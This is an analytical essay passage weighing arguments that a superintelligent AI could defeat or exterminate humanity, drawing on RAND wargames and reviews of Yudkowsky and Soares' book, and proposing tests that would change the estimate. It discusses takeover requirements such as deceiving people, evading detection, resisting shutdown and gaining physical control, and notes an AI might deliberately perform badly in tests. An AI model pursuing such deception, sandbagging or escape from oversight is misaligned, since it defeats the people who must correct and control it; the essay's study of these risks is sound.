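The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out disease, though the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the climate came closest to refuting their hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling such heating "a true extinction threat", though the report also said it was unclear what AI would contribute. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about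 but not impossible.

Other people can check a claim about a specific method. If a team estimates how much heating humans could survive, a climate scientist who disagrees can say where the calculation went wrong. Nobody can check a claim about an unnamed method in this way.

Proponents think the argument doesn't depend on which method the AI would use. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people secured the internet and the laboratories, a superintelligence would find another way to act. It might found a religion or buy robots to build a laboratory. They think it would most likely use a channel that nobody can anticipate today. They add that any channel through which such an AI could do good could also be used for harm. This is probably true, but some channels allow much more harm than others. An AI that can only mark proposed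 proofs as right or wrong has far fewer options than one that runs factories.

RAND's list is also incomplete. The report says that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so assessing three separately could understate the danger. An AI could also win a conflict without killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with nearly nine million inhabitants, surrendered soon afterwards. The Dutch army was already losing, so the bombing was not the only reason, but the country surrendered long before most of its people were in danger of dying. Vermeer's team studied extinction, so we can learn little from its findings about defeats of this kind.

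The most useful part of the study for the present argument does not depend on the choice of weapon. In all three cases, the researchers concluded, the AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over important physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

An AI that only wanted its own way would not need to aim for human extinction or maintain its computers without human help, but it would still need to control physical systems and either deceive people or win them over. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

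### Observations that would change the estimate

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of a company that works on automating jobs, write that one would expect a book with such a title to be full of evidence. Nobody can test the book's claim directly without risking the conflict it describes, but the premises imply things that people could observe beforehand.

| Test | Would raise confidence that the AI would win | Would lower it |
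|---|---|---|
| Experts judge an AI's unfamiliar designs before anyone builds them | They reject many designs that then work | They are usually right |
| An AI with fewer resources competes with expert teams in simulated conflicts | It overcomes larger handicaps as it becomes more capable | Its progress levels off |
| People and weaker AIs watch a stronger AI that is trying to hide a harmless task | They catch it less often as it improves | They keep catching it |
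| An AI develops new machines in a laboratory | It needs far fewer experiments than human teams | It needs about as many |

Asking experts to judge complete designs before they are tested is the most direct way to look for strong uncontainability. If the experts called fifty of a hundred designs hopeless and twenty of those fifty worked, the claim that an AI could use facts we lack would have a measurement behind it. The experts would have to record their opinions before the tests, because a successful design often looks obvious afterwards. Simulated conflicts would be harder to interpret, because people would have written the rules and left out whatever they did not know.

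Some relevant abilities are easier to track. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. There would be less reason to expect AIs to win if they stopped improving at these tasks, and more if they kept improving, because the conditions that most routes to winning share would become more likely to hold.

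A clever AI might deliberately perform badly in tests, so results that suggest it is safe would be only partly reassuring. But proponents cannot treat a failed escape as evidence of danger and also treat the absence of any attempt as evidence that the AI is hiding its intentions. At least one of these results has to lower their confidence. A fair test therefore needs both sides to say in advance how they would interpret each result.

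Kelsey Piper makes a related complaint in The Argument. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs, but she thinks they do not prove it. She points out that researchers have already learned a good deal from AIs' attempts at complicated deception. The best reason for not waiting is that what researchers learn from weak AIs may not apply to a superintelligence. That is also a reason to be unsure of the argument's conclusion, because both sides are predicting the behaviour of something nobody has seen.

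### Unknown methods and unknown obstacles

A sceptic can answer "some unknown method exists" with "some unknown obstacle exists". Neither claim names anything an opponent could examine, and history supports both. People in the 10th century did not foresee air conditioning, and the team that set out to build structures from diamond did not foresee that it could not see the surface well enough.

Predicted disasters often fail to happen for reasons few people expected. Alexander mentions overpopulation. Some governments responded to the fear of it by forcibly sterilising millions of people, but the predicted catastrophe never came. He also recalls that for weeks in early 2020 the media called a pandemic "speculative" when the virus had already escaped containment. Assuming that some unknown obstacle would prevent disaster would have been right about overpopulation but wrong about the pandemic.

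The AI wins if every step works on at least one route, so humans are safe only if every route has a step that fails. The AI's chances therefore rise with the number of routes and fall with the number of steps on each route.

Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to defeating humanity, and each step on a route is 90% likely to work. If each route has ten steps, it works about 35% of the time, and the chance that at least one route works is about 99%. If each route has fifty steps, it works only about 0.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one works is about 5%. The sceptic's unknown obstacles and the proponent's unknown methods could exist in either case, so we cannot tell who would win just from knowing that both exist.

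The AI has to discover a method before it can use it, but an obstacle can stop the AI even if no one knows the obstacle exists. This difference favours humans. But the AI can also search for methods and change its plans when it meets an obstacle, while the laws of nature do not change in response. People can add new obstacles, but only if they notice the attempt in time.

The AI has the advantage if it can fail several times without serious consequences, because it can learn where the obstacles are. Unknown obstacles are much more dangerous to it if its first failure would expose it and lead people to shut it down. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and avoid plans that could fail so badly, but it may not have a better plan.

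### Critics who accept the conclusion

A reader can reject the book and still accept this argument, as Piper's review shows. She calls the book "maddening" but agrees with about half of it, including this part. Besides the plot to shut a parent in a room, she describes young children who try to deceive one parent about what the other said, not realising that their parents can text each other. They are amazed when a parent works out what happened to the missing superglue, although there is a pool of it on the floor and more on a five-year-old's hands. They have too little experience to tell which clues will give them away.

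She adds that people would probably not carry out even a perfect plan to contain a superintelligence. The United States has struggled to keep its advanced chips from China, and people everywhere run AI-written code without checking it. This argument depends only on ordinary human carelessness, not on an unknown method. It is less persuasive about a conflict that is already obvious, because people who ignore a possible danger may still act once they can see it.

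Piper accepts this much, but she doubts that anyone will soon build an AI that surpasses humans at everything, and expects systems that are superintelligent in only some respects. She also thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book's examples do not quite make sense and that it leaves some premises unexplained. In *Book Review*, published by the AI publication Transformer, the reviewer calls the book a chore to read but thinks it should be a wake-up call. Timothy B. Lee, at Understanding AI, finds the case unconvincing but is struck by how many people in the AI industry think the technology could threaten humanity's existence.

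Alexander puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, but he doubts that the AI would need a plan as elaborate as Sable's. He expects investors to compete to build automated factories and people to put AI in charge of them. If he is right, sceptics who ask how an AI could gain physical power have an answer that requires no unknown science. The AI would still have to keep that power once people wanted it back.
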